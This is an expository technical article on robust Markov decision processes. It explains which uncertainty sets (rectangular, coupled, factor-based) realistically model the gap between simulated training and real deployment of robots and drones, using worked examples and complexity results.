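# Which Uncertainty Sets Realistically Model Deployment Shift for Learned Agents

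## Robust Markov decision processes and deployment shift

A robust Markov decision process is a mathematical model for choosing actions step by step when the probabilities of what happens next are uncertain. The designer specifies a set of possible probability tables, called the uncertainty set, and looks for the policy with the best worst-case result over that set. The idea comes from operations research, where the probabilities are usually estimated from past records.

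Engineers train many robot controllers in simulators, where falls do no damage, and then run the controllers on real machines that behave somewhat differently. An uncertainty set could also represent these differences. How realistic the set is depends on which environments it contains, and the sets that computers can handle efficiently rest on strong assumptions about how environments may differ.

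### A robot with two routes

An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) has states, actions, rewards, and a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action. For example, a wheeled robot that carries parcels across a warehouse might have three states: ready with a parcel, halfway along a corridor, or stuck at the foot of a ramp. When it is ready, it can deliver the parcel and return for the next one in one step by the ramp or two steps by the corridor. It occasionally slips off the ramp and then stays stuck permanently. Each delivery earns a reward of 1.

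The transition kernel is the full table of next-state probabilities, P(s' | s, a). Here the only uncertain entry is q, the probability that a ramp crossing succeeds. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest policies use only the current state, while policies with memory also use past observations and actions.

To compare policies we need a single score, and the usual one is the expected discounted return,

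R(π, P) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, suggests reading 1 − γ as the chance, at each step, that the process stops and pays nothing more.

Let γ be 0.99. With probability q, a robot that always takes the ramp earns 1 and then faces the same problem one step later, so its return V satisfies V = q(1 + γV), which gives V = q/(1 − γq). A robot that always takes the corridor never falls but earns its reward only every second step, so its return is γ/(1 − γ²), or about 49.7.

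Suppose q is 0.995 in the simulator. The ramp then has a value of 66.6, and the optimal policy takes it. If the true q is 0.98, the same policy has a return of 32.9. An error of 1.5 percentage points in one entry of the table roughly halves the return and makes the ramp the worse route. The loss is so large because the robot can make each later delivery only if it has not yet fallen.

### The worst case over a set

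The kernel that the designer starts from, usually a simulator or an estimate from data, is the nominal model. Around it the designer places an uncertainty set U of kernels, and the robust problem is

max over π of min over P in U of R(π, P).

This is often described as a game in which the designer announces a policy and an imagined adversary, often called "nature", then picks the kernel in U that gives that policy the lowest return. In the warehouse, let U contain every q from 0.98 to 0.999. Against the ramp policy, the adversary picks 0.98, which reduces the return to 32.9. The corridor policy returns 49.7 whichever q the adversary picks, so it is the robust choice. If the simulator was right, the corridor policy returns about a quarter less than the ramp policy would have.

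The game against an adversary is a way to compute a guarantee and does not assume that a real adversary exists. If the true kernel lies in U, the robust policy achieves at least its worst-case value over U. Grand-Clément gives the statistical version, in which the guarantee holds with at least the probability that U contains the true kernel. There is no guarantee for a kernel outside U.

With a single known kernel, some policy that depends only on the current state is always optimal, but Grand-Clément shows that this can fail with just two possible kernels. In his example, one of two actions leads to a state with a reward of 1 and the other to a state with no reward. An adversary fixes which is which at the start, and the agent chooses again every second step. An agent without memory can do no better than choose at random each time, while one with memory can choose at random once, see the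 result, and choose correctly from then on. At γ = 0.99, his formulas give a worst-case expected discounted return of about 24.9 without memory and 49.3 with it.

### Where the idea came from

*Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* (Satia and Lave, 1973) already contained the max-min formulation, along with a Bayesian alternative that puts a probability distribution over the unknown kernel. Two later lines of work made the max-min version practical. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002 technical report; journal version 2005) builds the region of possible kernels from data, as a statistical confidence region around the estimated probabilities, and shows that the extra computation is modest. Iyengar had criticized earlier work for not discussing how to construct such a region and for posing problems that took at least ten times the effort of an ordinary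 MDP. *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) reaches much the same result. Its motivation, as in the warehouse example, is that optimal policies may be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, which are often poorly estimated in practice.

Iyengar tested the method on randomly generated problems in which the agent must decide when to stop a random process and collect a reward. With a 95% confidence region, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary policy under the estimated probabilities, but its worst-case value was more than 2.5 times as high. The robust policy is by construction the best policy for that worst case, so only the size of the margin is informative. The two policies apparently differed in just a few critical states. Iyengar described the experiments as "quite preliminary".

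*Robust Dynamic Routing of Aircraft under Uncertainty*, by Nilim, El Ghaoui and Duong, simulates a 360-nautical-mile flight with a possible storm across its path. Pilots at the time treated the whole forecast zone as closed, which lengthened the simulated flight by 51.5%. A policy that knew the exact storm probabilities and could change course as new information arrived cut the delay to 8.02%. But aviation forecasts at the time were far from exact, with a false alarm rate of 0.75 and only 28% of storms caught. When the probabilities contained errors, the ordinary optimal policy suffered a delay of at least 25.1%, and the robust policy did almost 10% better. In this one simulated flight with one storm, the ordinary policy still beat the traditional detour by a wide margin despite the wrong probabilities, and robustness added a smaller improvement.

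In both studies the uncertainty set represents the uncertainty that remains given the past records, so it shrinks as the records get longer. This approach does not work for a simulator. An engineer can draw as many samples from a simulator as the computing budget allows, and a confidence region will shrink around the simulator's probabilities even if the probabilities on the warehouse floor are different. A robot's uncertainty set has to be based on knowledge of how real environments differ from simulated ones, which is much harder to specify than a confidence level.

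### What the robot cannot see

An MDP assumes that the agent observes the state. Real robots have only sensor readings, and the standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP adds to the MDP a set of possible observations and an observation model O(z | s), the probability of reading z when the true state is s. The agent keeps a belief, a probability distribution over states that it updates from its actions and observations, and its policy maps beliefs to actions. In practice, a robot's controller often uses a compact summary of its recent readings instead of a belief.

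*Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), describes how to turn a finite list of possible environments into a POMDP in which the environment itself is hidden. The POMDP has one copy of the states for each environment, and the agent can't see which copy it is in. An agent with memory can then infer which environment it faces, as in Grand-Clément's two-kernel example. The drawback is computational, because no algorithm can find optimal policies for every POMDP with an unlimited horizon. Robust POMDPs, which add an uncertainty set, are at least as hard.

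### Where deployment differs from training

Deployment shift is any difference between training and use in dynamics, sensing, timing or scene. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) distinguishes the reality gap from the performance gap. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and real environments, measured by the distance between their transition models and between their observation models. The performance gap is the absolute difference between a given policy's return in simulation and its return in reality. A large error in the transition model may not affect a policy's return. The corridor robot's return, for example, does not depend on how slippery the ramp is. A small performance gap does not imply a high return either, since a robot that never leaves its dock earns zero in both environments. The robust objective is to achieve a high return in the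 worst environment, not equal returns.

It helps to sort shifts by where they enter the loop between robot and world.

Dynamics covers how bodies move and touch. Real materials deform under pressure, friction changes with speed, and contacts can switch between sticking, slipping and separating. Simulators use simpler models, such as contact at a single point, to save computing time. Mass and friction are also hard to measure, and they can change as parts wear. Aljalbout and colleagues add that when simulators include random disturbances at all, they typically use simple noise that lacks the correlations in space and time found in real disturbances.

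Actuation errors occur when the motor does not carry out a correct command accurately. The battery can cause such errors, though the survey lists it under dynamics. Motor torque scales with battery voltage, which drops under load and varies with temperature and age. A robot that accelerates hard can therefore lack torque when it needs it most, and simulators rarely model this.

A sensing shift changes the POMDP's observation function O but leaves the transition function P the same. For example, the warehouse robot's camera may be noisier than the simulated one, or its lens may be smeared.

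Timing is easy to overlook because an MDP represents time only as steps. In deployment, a sensor reading may arrive late, or a command may take effect after the robot has left the state in which the command was chosen. The next state then depends on earlier commands that have not yet taken effect as well as on the latest one, so the designer's state space is no longer complete.

The scene is everything around the robot, including the layout, lighting, people, and objects such as a pallet left in the corridor. Simulated humans usually follow predefined motion patterns with a few basic reactions, unlike real people.

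These categories overlap in practice. One cold morning can weaken the battery and fog the camera together.

### Four questions for an uncertainty set

*Does the set contain the environments that occur?* The guarantee covers only kernels in the set, so leaving out an environment that occurs is the dangerous kind of mistake. Technical conditions that look harmless can cause such omissions. Suilen and colleagues point out that solution methods often require any transition with probability zero in one kernel to have probability zero in all of them. In the warehouse model the robot always leaves the corridor after one step, so under this condition no kernel in the set can describe a pallet that traps it there. If a pallet did trap the robot, the corridor policy would earn nothing, despite its guaranteed 49.7.

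Enlarging an uncertainty set can only lower the worst-case return, and a policy that prepares for impossible environments gives up return for no benefit. Suppose a robot crosses a tilting platform on every round trip. A tilt that makes the way out steeper makes the way back gentler. A set that varies the two slopes separately includes a platform that is steep in both directions, and this impossible platform becomes the worst case. *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) reports that the most widely used sets are rectangular, meaning that the probabilities at each state vary independently of those at other states. Another approach draws environments from ranges of simulator settings such as friction and mass. Whether it includes impossible environments depends on which combinations of settings those ranges allow.

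Whether an uncertainty set is realistic also depends on when its adversary can change the transition kernel and what the adversary can observe. The set includes impossible environments if the adversary has too much freedom and omits real ones if it has too little. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, separate an adversary who picks the kernel once from one who may pick again at every step. They found the fixed version more attractive statistically, but it seemed hard to solve, so they solved the varying version as a bound on it. A floor whose polish stays the same resembles the fixed version. A draining battery fits neither very well, because it changes gradually and mostly in one direction. Iyengar warned that an adversary whose present choice never limits its later ones "is not always appropriate". Observation matters too.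 In a small example from Suilen and colleagues, the agent can secure an expected reward of 75 if the adversary must choose without seeing the agent's latest action, but only 55 if the adversary sees it first.

An uncertainty set should vary the part of the model that changes at deployment. A set of transition kernels varies only P. If the robot's lens is smeared, the observation function O has changed, and enlarging the set of kernels will not necessarily help the policy cope. The designer could vary O as well, or enlarge the state to include the condition of the lens or the commands still on their way to the motors. Either choice gives a different uncertainty set and usually makes the problem harder to solve.

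## Rectangular sets, in which every state changes on its own

Rectangular sets are named after a rectangle in the plane, where the values allowed for one coordinate do not depend on the other. The designer decides which next-state probabilities are possible at each state, and the set contains every kernel the adversary can build by picking one option at each state, including impossible ones like the platform that is steep in both directions.

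The term has two versions. In an sa-rectangular set, the adversary chooses separately for each state and action. Write U(s, a) for the marginal at a state-action pair, meaning the next-state distributions that the set allows after action a in state s. The set is sa-rectangular if

U = product over all pairs (s, a) of U(s, a),

so that a kernel P belongs to U exactly when P(· | s, a) lies in U(s, a) for every pair. The methods of Iyengar and of Nilim and El Ghaoui rely on this property. Grand-Clément and colleagues credit Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) with a looser version, the s-rectangular set. Here the marginal U(s) contains lists of distributions, one distribution for each action, and

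U = product over all states s of U(s).

The adversary still chooses separately at each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state may depend on each other. Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular, but the converse is false.

The difference matters when one unknown affects several actions in the same state. In Grand-Clément's two-kernel example, the adversary fixes which of two actions leads to a reward. Only one state has uncertain transitions, so the set is s-rectangular. Choosing at random protects the agent. An sa-rectangular version would let the adversary choose each action's transitions separately and make both actions lead to the state with no reward, so the agent would earn nothing whatever it did.

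### The robust update

Suppose a drone has to fetch a sample from a remote site in a wind that keeps one direction for the whole trip. There are two possible environments: a tailwind out and a headwind back, or the reverse. Flying out succeeds with probability 0.95 in a tailwind and 0.80 in a headwind. Flying back succeeds with probability 0.95 in a tailwind and 0.70 in a headwind, because the drone is heavier on the return. Once at the site, the drone can instead return by ground, which succeeds with probability 0.80 in any wind. The operator can also send a ground vehicle for the whole round trip, which succeeds with probability 0.68. The score is the probability of bringing the sample home, with no discounting because the trip is short.

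For a known kernel, the standard method is value iteration. It starts from a guess V(s) of what each state is worth and repeatedly replaces the guess with the reward and discounted next value that the best action yields on average. The robust version for an sa-rectangular set inserts a minimum:

new V(s) = max over a of { min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ] },

where the sum runs over next states s′.

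For the drone, we calculate values backwards from the end of the trip. Being home with the sample is worth 1 and losing it is worth 0. At the remote site, the lowest success probability for flying back is 0.70, while the ground return succeeds with probability 0.80 in any wind, so the site is worth 0.80. At the base, the lowest success probability for flying out is 0.80, so flying out is worth 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. Using the ground vehicle is worth 0.68, so the robust choice is to leave the drone at home.

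Each of these minimizations involved a single state and action. The minimum for flying out assumed a headwind on the way out, and the minimum for flying back assumed a headwind on the way back. The product structure justifies combining them. In a rectangular set, the adversary can take the row for the base from one kernel and the row for the site from another, and the resulting table is still in the set. The separate minima therefore describe one kernel that is worst for every state and action. Without the product structure, such a kernel may not exist.

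In an s-rectangular set, the adversary must choose one list of distributions that covers all the actions at a state. The agent may then gain by randomizing, and the update becomes

new V(s) = max over π(· | s) of { min over p in U(s) of Σ π(a | s) Σ p(s′ | a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ] },

where the outer sum runs over actions. The agent may need to mix several actions, but Grand-Clément shows that for a closed convex set it never needs more than one plus the number of dimensions in which U(s) varies. If one unknown number drives all the uncertainty at a state along a straight line, two actions are enough.

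Each sweep of the update multiplies the largest error by at most γ. At γ = 0.99, about 460 sweeps make it a hundred times smaller. The update converges whether or not the set is rectangular, and rectangularity affects only the interpretation of the final value.

Once the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary faces its own MDP, with the same states, an action at each state s chosen from U(s), and the negative of the agent's reward. Value iteration depends on a property of ordinary MDPs, that the choice made in one state never limits the choices available in another. The adversary's MDP has this property when the uncertainty set is rectangular, because the set is then a product of the U(s).

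### What a steady wind allows

The true wind cannot oppose the drone in both directions. To see what this is worth, suppose the drone flies out and then flies back with probability x, returning by ground otherwise. If it had a tailwind on the way out, it succeeds with probability

0.95 × [0.70x + 0.80(1 − x)] = 0.76 − 0.095x.

If it had a headwind on the way out, it succeeds with probability

0.80 × [0.95x + 0.80(1 − x)] = 0.64 + 0.12x.

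The worse of the two is highest when they are equal, at x ≈ 0.558, where both are about 0.707. This is the best guarantee for a flying plan without memory. Such a plan must randomize to beat the ground vehicle's 0.68, since always flying back guarantees only 0.665 and always returning by ground only 0.64.

A drone can do better if it infers the wind on the way out, for instance by comparing its airspeed with its ground speed. After a tailwind, it returns by ground and succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. After a headwind, it flies back and succeeds with probability 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76.

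| Plan | Tailwind out, headwind back | Headwind out, tailwind back | Guarantee in a steady wind | Guarantee over the rectangular set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground vehicle both ways | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Fly out, return by ground | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Fly both ways | 0.665 | 0.76 | 0.665 | 0.56 |
| Fly out, fly back with probability 0.558 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.595 |
| Fly out, infer the wind, then choose | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.56 |

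The plan that infers the wind is the best in a steady wind but ties for last over the rectangular set. After a headwind on the way out, the drone flies back expecting a tailwind, but the rectangular set contains an environment with a second headwind, where the inference is useless. Preparing for that environment means using the ground vehicle, which fails 32% of the time, when a failure rate of 24% was achievable.

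### Why general sets are hard

The natural remedy is to keep the two real winds and drop the impossible combinations. With two winds and two legs this takes a few lines of algebra, but in general it is very hard. Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, credit Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem with proving that robust MDPs with general uncertainty sets are strongly NP-hard, even when the sets are convex. NP-hard means that an algorithm that solved every case in time polynomial in the problem's size would also give polynomial-time algorithms for a huge class of other problems, for which nobody has found one. "Strongly" means that the problem stays hard even when all its numbers are small.

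The difficulty arises even when the policy is fixed and the only task is to find its worst case. Grand-Clément gives a short proof, adapted from one by Joel Goh and coauthors. In the proof, one-way roads join n towns. A traveller starts in town A, earns a reward of 1 whenever it is there, and makes no decisions. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road, and the probabilities of the roads out of each town must add up to 1, as in any kernel. The probabilities of the roads into each town must also add up to 1, which couples the towns.

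To lower the return, the adversary must keep the traveller away from A for as long as possible. The extra rule limits the average time between visits to n steps, so the return cannot fall below 1/(1 − γⁿ). The adversary can reach this bound only if the roads allow a tour that passes through every town exactly once before returning to A. Computing the worst case would therefore also settle whether such a tour exists, which is the NP-hard Hamiltonian cycle problem. Without the rule about incoming roads, the set would be rectangular, and the robust update would find the worst case one town at a time.

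### Only rectangular sets fit the update

The NP-hardness result covers the full range of possible sets, so some useful coupled sets might still work with the robust update. Grand-Clément and colleagues call a set compatible with dynamic programming if the update for a fixed policy converges to that policy's true worst-case return for every memoryless policy, reward function, starting distribution and discount factor. They prove that the compatible sets are exactly the rectangular ones among compact convex sets (sets that are closed and bounded and contain every mixture of their members).

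Their proof uses a condition called simultaneous solvability. It requires that, for any choice of a linear cost on the next-state probabilities at each state, some single kernel in the set minimizes the cost at every state at once. Any compatible set must satisfy this condition, because a designer can produce any such costs by choosing the rewards and setting the discount factor to zero. A convex set that satisfies it must contain every combination of the extreme points of its marginals, and therefore the whole product. The drone's two winds fail the condition because, if the cost at each state is the chance of a successful flight, one wind minimizes it at the base and the other at the site.

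The theorem is limited to sets that work for all reward functions, including those that depend on the next state. If rewards can't depend on the next state, some other sets also qualify, among them the r-rectangular sets, which build all their rows from a few shared factors. The theorem also needs convexity, since adding a point to the middle of a finite rectangular set can destroy the product structure without affecting any minimum. Grand-Clément and colleagues rule out a new kind of set that works with the standard update whatever the rewards, but they say explicitly that other methods may solve a coupled problem.

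Another drawback of coupling is that the best action in a state can depend on where the agent started. A drone that starts at the base and has no memory should fly back from the site with probability 0.558. A drone that starts at the site, not knowing the wind, should always return by ground, which guarantees 0.80. Grand-Clément's lecture notes prove that, among compact convex sets, only the s-rectangular ones guarantee, for all rewards, a single policy that is optimal for every probability distribution over starting states. This result also covers policies with memory.

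### The rectangular extension

Any uncertainty set can be turned into a rectangular one by collecting its marginals and allowing every combination of them:

Rec(U) = product over all states s of { P(· | s, ·) : P in U }.

The s-rectangular extension of U is the smallest s-rectangular set that contains U. The sa-rectangular extension is the smallest sa-rectangular set that contains U, and it is at least as large. For the drone, the extension of the two real winds has four members, because it adds a headwind both ways and a tailwind both ways. Only the headwind matters to a worst-case calculation. The number of additions can grow very quickly. If the designer intended two kernels that differ at 20 states, the extension contains more than a million.

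Grand-Clément and colleagues show that applying the robust update to a coupled set gives the worst case over the set's rectangular extension. The calculation converges as usual, so a designer may not notice the substitution. The result is a valid lower bound on the true worst-case return, but it may be loose. For the plan of flying both ways, the bound is 0.56, while the true worst-case return is 0.665.

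The extension can also be interpreted as letting the kernel change over time. Grand-Clément proves that if the adversary may choose a new kernel from U at every step, after seeing the current state, the worst case for any memoryless policy is the same as over fixed kernels in the s-rectangular extension. If the adversary also sees the agent's action before choosing, the worst case is the same as over fixed kernels in the sa-rectangular extension.

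The proof uses two facts. First, when the agent is in state s, only the row for s affects what happens next. The adversary can use whichever kernel in U has the worst row for s and switch kernels at the next state, so coupling between rows no longer restricts it. Second, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP, as described above, and such an MDP always has an optimal policy that makes the same choice on every visit to a state. The adversary therefore gains nothing by changing its choices once it has picked the worst row for each state. For the drone, this adversary is a wind that reverses as soon as the drone reaches the site. An adversary that must choose before seeing the state is weaker, and the equivalence does not extend to it in general.

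The equivalence can also fail when the agent has memory and the set is not convex. Grand-Clément's two-kernel set is already s-rectangular, so the extension adds nothing to it. But if the adversary may choose again on each visit, an agent with memory has nothing to learn, and its guarantee falls from 49.3 to 24.9, the same as for an agent without memory. This gap disappears for convex s-rectangular sets.

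Replacing a coupled set with its extension never removes an environment, because the extension contains the original set. The extension adds every other combination that the marginals allow, including some that may be impossible, so the errors it introduces are all on the side of caution. If a real environment is missing from a rectangular set, at least one marginal is too small. For example, a stronger headwind might reduce the outbound flight's success probability to 0.60. No combination of the rows above includes that wind, because every row for the outbound flight has a success probability of at least 0.80.

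### Two meanings of independence

A rectangular set includes cases where a storm or a power failure causes faults in many places at once. Papers on robust MDPs often describe rectangularity as an independence assumption, which can wrongly suggest that faults in different places must be unrelated and that the set excludes these cases.

Two events are statistically independent if the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities. Rectangularity instead concerns which options the adversary has. In a rectangular set, a bad choice at one state does not prevent a bad choice at another, and neither choice is assigned a probability. Grand-Clément notes that if the components of a random quantity are statistically independent, the set of values it can take is rectangular. The reverse does not hold, since strongly correlated quantities can also take every combination of values.

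Suppose each leg of the drone's trip has a 10% chance of severe turbulence. If the two events are independent, both legs are severe in 1% of trips. If one storm system causes both, the figure could be as high as 10%, and an analyst who wrongly assumes independence will underestimate it. Using a rectangular set leads to the opposite error, because a set that allows severe turbulence on each leg also allows it on both legs of the same trip, and the worst-case calculation treats that coincidence as certain. If 20 states each have an independent 5% chance of being at their worst, the probability that all 20 are at once is about 10⁻²⁶.

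A marginal can still leave out realistic faults if its designer wrongly assumes statistical independence. Suppose the drone has two position sensors, and each fails during a given step with a probability between 0.01 and 0.02. A designer who multiplies these numbers will let the probability that both fail in the same step range from 0.0001 to 0.0004. If a loose connector disables both sensors at once with probability 0.01, this common-cause fault lies outside the marginal, and taking a product over states does not add it. The designer can include it by widening the range for joint failures at each state, which keeps the set rectangular.

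### When the assumption fits

A rectangular set is exactly right for some problems. The wind between tall buildings may well reverse while the drone is at the site. The drone could then face a headwind in both directions, so the operator is right to send the ground vehicle. The assumption also suits unknowns that are separate, such as floor patches that wear independently, or transition probabilities estimated from different records for each state.

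A designer can sometimes make the assumption fit by adding information to the state. Suppose the model splits the drone's arrival at the site into two states, one with a tailwind and one with a headwind, and gives each state only the return probabilities that match. The adversary now chooses the wind once, at the base, and the rectangular update returns 0.76, the same value as the plan that infers the wind. This works only if the drone can observe the condition. Each condition to remember also multiplies the number of states, so having many of them requires much more computation.

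The main practical argument for rectangular sets is that computers can solve large problems with them. The minimum inside the update looks like an extra optimization problem for every state and action, but for common sets it reduces to a formula. Suppose that each next-state distribution may differ from the nominal one by at most β, measured as the sum of the absolute differences. The adversary's best move is to shift a probability of β/2 from the most valuable state to the least valuable one. As Kumar and colleagues show, the robust update is then the ordinary update minus a penalty of

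γβ × (max V − min V) / 2,

provided β is small enough that no probability becomes negative. They also treat s-rectangular sets in which all the actions at a state share one budget for deviations. For this distance and for the Euclidean one, their robust value iteration has the same time complexity as the ordinary version. Under the first distance, the optimal policy spreads its choices equally over the few best actions.

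These results concern approximate solutions, which iterative methods can make as accurate as desired. Exact solutions are harder to compute, even with rectangular sets. In *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, Suilen and Pérez (2026) study whether any policy has a worst-case return above a given threshold, for sets defined by linear inequalities. For an ordinary MDP, a computer can answer this in polynomial time. For sa-rectangular sets, they prove that the problem is in NP, which means a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The proposed solution is a policy that picks one action in each state, and they compute its worst case with a single linear program. They also show that policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, runs in polynomial time if the discount factor is fixed.

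For s-rectangular sets, they give a weaker upper bound, placing the problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory but possibly much more time. One obstacle is that the optimal policy may have to randomize with irrational probabilities. In a two-state example from Grand-Clément's notes, every number in the problem is simple, yet the optimal memoryless policy takes one action with probability √3 − 1 (about 0.732).

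Suilen and Pérez show that, even for sa-rectangular convex sets, the threshold question is at least as hard as deciding who wins a parity game, a type of two-player game on a graph. Whether parity games can be solved in polynomial time is, in their words, a "long-standing open question", and a polynomial-time algorithm for rectangular robust MDPs would settle it. So rectangularity makes robust problems far easier than they are in general, but perhaps not as easy as ordinary MDPs.

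Their experiments give some idea of running times on a laptop-class processor with 32 GB of memory. They measured how similar two states of a small grid world are by reformulating the task as an sa-rectangular robust MDP. With 625 states, policy iteration took about 15 seconds and a form of value iteration took 333 seconds. With 10,000 states, the times were about 6.5 minutes and 88 minutes. With 160,000 states, policy iteration ran out of memory during its first evaluation, and value iteration did not finish within two hours. The sets in this test had no closed formula for the inner minimum, so value iteration had to solve a separate linear program for every state and action in each sweep. The formulas of Kumar and colleagues avoid these linear programs, but only for the sets they cover.

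## Sets that tie states together

A coupled set can leave out impossible combinations, such as the platform that is steep in both directions. No known efficient method works for every coupled set, so researchers have looked for ties between states that keep the calculation manageable. Some of these ties do not restrict the adversary at all. Others work only if the agent can observe things that a robot often cannot.

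### Shared factors

In a factor model, every next-state distribution is a mixture of the same few distributions, called factors. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, studied sets of the form

P(· | s, a) = Σᵢ uᵢ(s, a) wᵢ, with wᵢ in Wᵢ for i = 1, …, m,

where the weights uᵢ(s, a) are known, are never negative and add up to 1. The adversary picks each factor wᵢ from its own set Wᵢ, whatever it picks for the other factors. A change to one factor affects every state that uses it, and this ties the states together. These sets have the name r-rectangular because the original papers write r for the number of factors. Every sa-rectangular set has this form if each state-action pair gets its own factor, so the model says something new only when there are fewer factors than pairs.

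Suppose the operator of a warehouse robot knows how often each task causes a jam, but not what follows a jam at a new site. The robot may restart by itself, wait for a worker, or go to the repair shop. One factor can describe the aftermath of every jam, with the chance of a jam as its weight. The model suits shifts in which an event has the same unknown consequences wherever it happens. Joel Goh and coauthors had already used it in medicine to compare the worst-case costs of two screening guidelines for colorectal cancer.

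Ordinary movement fits the model less well, because a factor is a distribution over destinations. A robot that can move with certainty to any of 100 floor cells needs at least 100 factors, one for each cell.

If rewards do not depend on the next state, the robust update is simple:

βᵢ = min over w in Wᵢ of Σ w(s′) V(s′),

new V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ Σᵢ uᵢ(s, a) βᵢ }.

Each sweep needs one minimization per factor instead of one per state-action pair. Goyal and Grand-Clement also prove that some optimal policy picks a single action in each state, so the agent never needs to randomize.

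### An experiment with a worn machine

Goyal and Grand-Clement tested the model on a maintenance problem with ten states. Eight states describe how worn a machine is and two describe repairs. At each step the operator either does nothing or orders a repair. The machine earns 20 per step in all but the most worn state, where it earns nothing. A normal repair step earns 18 and a long repair step earns 10. The discount factor is 0.8.

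The nominal model has 20 next-state distributions, one for each state-action pair, and 12 factors reproduced them with very small errors. In the factor set, each probability in a factor can change by at most τ, and the absolute changes within one factor can add up to at most √10 τ. In the comparison set, which is s-rectangular, each transition probability can change by at most τ, and the absolute changes at one state, over both actions, can add up to at most √20 τ. In the table, 100 is the return of the ordinary optimal policy under the nominal model.

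| τ | Ordinary policy, worst case in factor set | Ordinary policy, worst case in s-rectangular set | s-rectangular robust policy, worst case in its own set | s-rectangular robust policy, nominal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 94.40 | 91.74 | 91.90 | 99.28 |
| 0.07 | 92.21 | 88.56 | 89.09 | 98.53 |
| 0.09 | 90.04 | 85.46 | 86.62 | 97.81 |

The ordinary policy lost about a third less over the factor set than over the s-rectangular set with the same τ. Goyal and Grand-Clement concluded that the factor set is less conservative. The robust policy for the factor set matched the ordinary policy at all three values of τ, so using this set changed only the estimated risk. The robust policy for the s-rectangular set randomized between actions. At τ = 0.09, it raised the worst case by 1.2 points but lost 2.2 points under the nominal model.

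### Why the shared factors did not restrict the adversary

Grand-Clément and colleagues later proved that, when rewards do not depend on the next state, a compact r-rectangular set gives every memoryless policy the same worst case as its rectangular extension. The extension removes all the ties between states, so the ties do not explain the milder worst case in that setting.

The jams show why. The worst way for a jam to end, say in the repair shop, is the same everywhere, because a robot in the repair shop has the same prospects whether it jammed on the ramp or in the corridor. The adversary must choose one aftermath for all jams, but it would choose the same one for each jam separately. The update therefore has a single minimum βᵢ, which does not depend on the state or action.

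The machine's rewards depend only on its current state, so the theorem applies to the experiment, and the ties between states explain none of the difference in the table. The two findings are compatible because the theorem compares a factor set only with the rectangular set that has the same marginals, and the two sets in the experiment had different marginals.

The budgets probably account for most of the gap. The ordinary policy takes one action in each state, and in the s-rectangular set the adversary can use the state's whole budget of √20 τ, or about 4.5τ, on that action. A mixture of factors can't change by more than its factors do, so the factor set allows a change of at most √10 τ, or about 3.2τ. The ratio of these budgets is 0.71, close to the ratio of the measured losses, which is about 0.68 at each value of τ. Goyal and Grand-Clement noted that the factor set puts no joint limit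 on the two actions, so it is not a subset of the s-rectangular set.

The theorem also limits what factor sets can describe. When a steady wind helps the drone on one leg and hinders it on the other, the adversary has to accept a better outcome in one state to get a worse one in another. Factor sets never force this trade if rewards don't depend on the next state. Grand-Clément shows that no policy with memory has a better guarantee over these sets than the best memoryless one, so learning about a new environment can't improve a robot's guarantee beyond that. Letting the weights vary as well, separately for each state and action, does not help, because the enlarged set still has the same worst cases as its rectangular extension.

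Ties between states can matter when rewards depend on the next state. Suppose a trip to the repair shop carries a larger penalty from the far end of the warehouse, while waiting for a worker carries a larger penalty on the ramp, where the robot blocks traffic. The worst outcome then differs from place to place, and the adversary can't choose the worst one for each place because its choices are tied together.

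But Grand-Clément's notes prove that computing the worst case of a fixed policy is then NP-hard, even with one factor. The proof, which he found with OpenAI's ChatGPT, uses a network of people, some of whom know each other. The adversary chooses a distribution p, and at each step the process visits a person drawn from p, regardless of earlier steps. The reward is 0 if the new person knows the previous one and 1 otherwise, including when the same person comes up twice in a row. The adversary does best by spreading p evenly over the largest group in which everyone knows everyone else. If this group has k members, the same person comes up again with probability 1/k, and at γ = 0.5 the worst-case return is 1/k. Computing the worst case therefore gives the size of the largest such group, which is NP-hard to find.

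Memory also becomes valuable again. In another one-factor example from the notes, which has two states, the adversary fixes the probability that the next state is the first one. The agent bets on whether the state will stay the same or change, and a wrong bet gives a reward of −1. At γ = 0.99, the best memoryless policy guarantees a discounted return of about −33.3. A policy that watches one draw and then always bets on the state that came up guarantees about −25.2.

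Factor sets still have some practical advantages. The designer specifies a few factors instead of a distribution for every state and action, each sweep of the update takes less computation, and knowledge about shared causes can lead to smaller marginals. But a rectangular set with the same marginals gives the same worst-case returns.

### Factors in linear models

A related set is designed for problems with too many states to list. In a linear MDP, a known list of d features describes each state-action pair, and the next-state distribution is

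P(s′ | s, a) = Σᵢ φᵢ(s, a) μᵢ(s′), with μᵢ in Mᵢ for i = 1, …, d.

The adversary chooses each μᵢ separately, which makes the set d-rectangular. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to 2022 and credits it with making robust value iteration practical in high-dimensional problems. Researchers have also used it widely to learn from previously recorded data.

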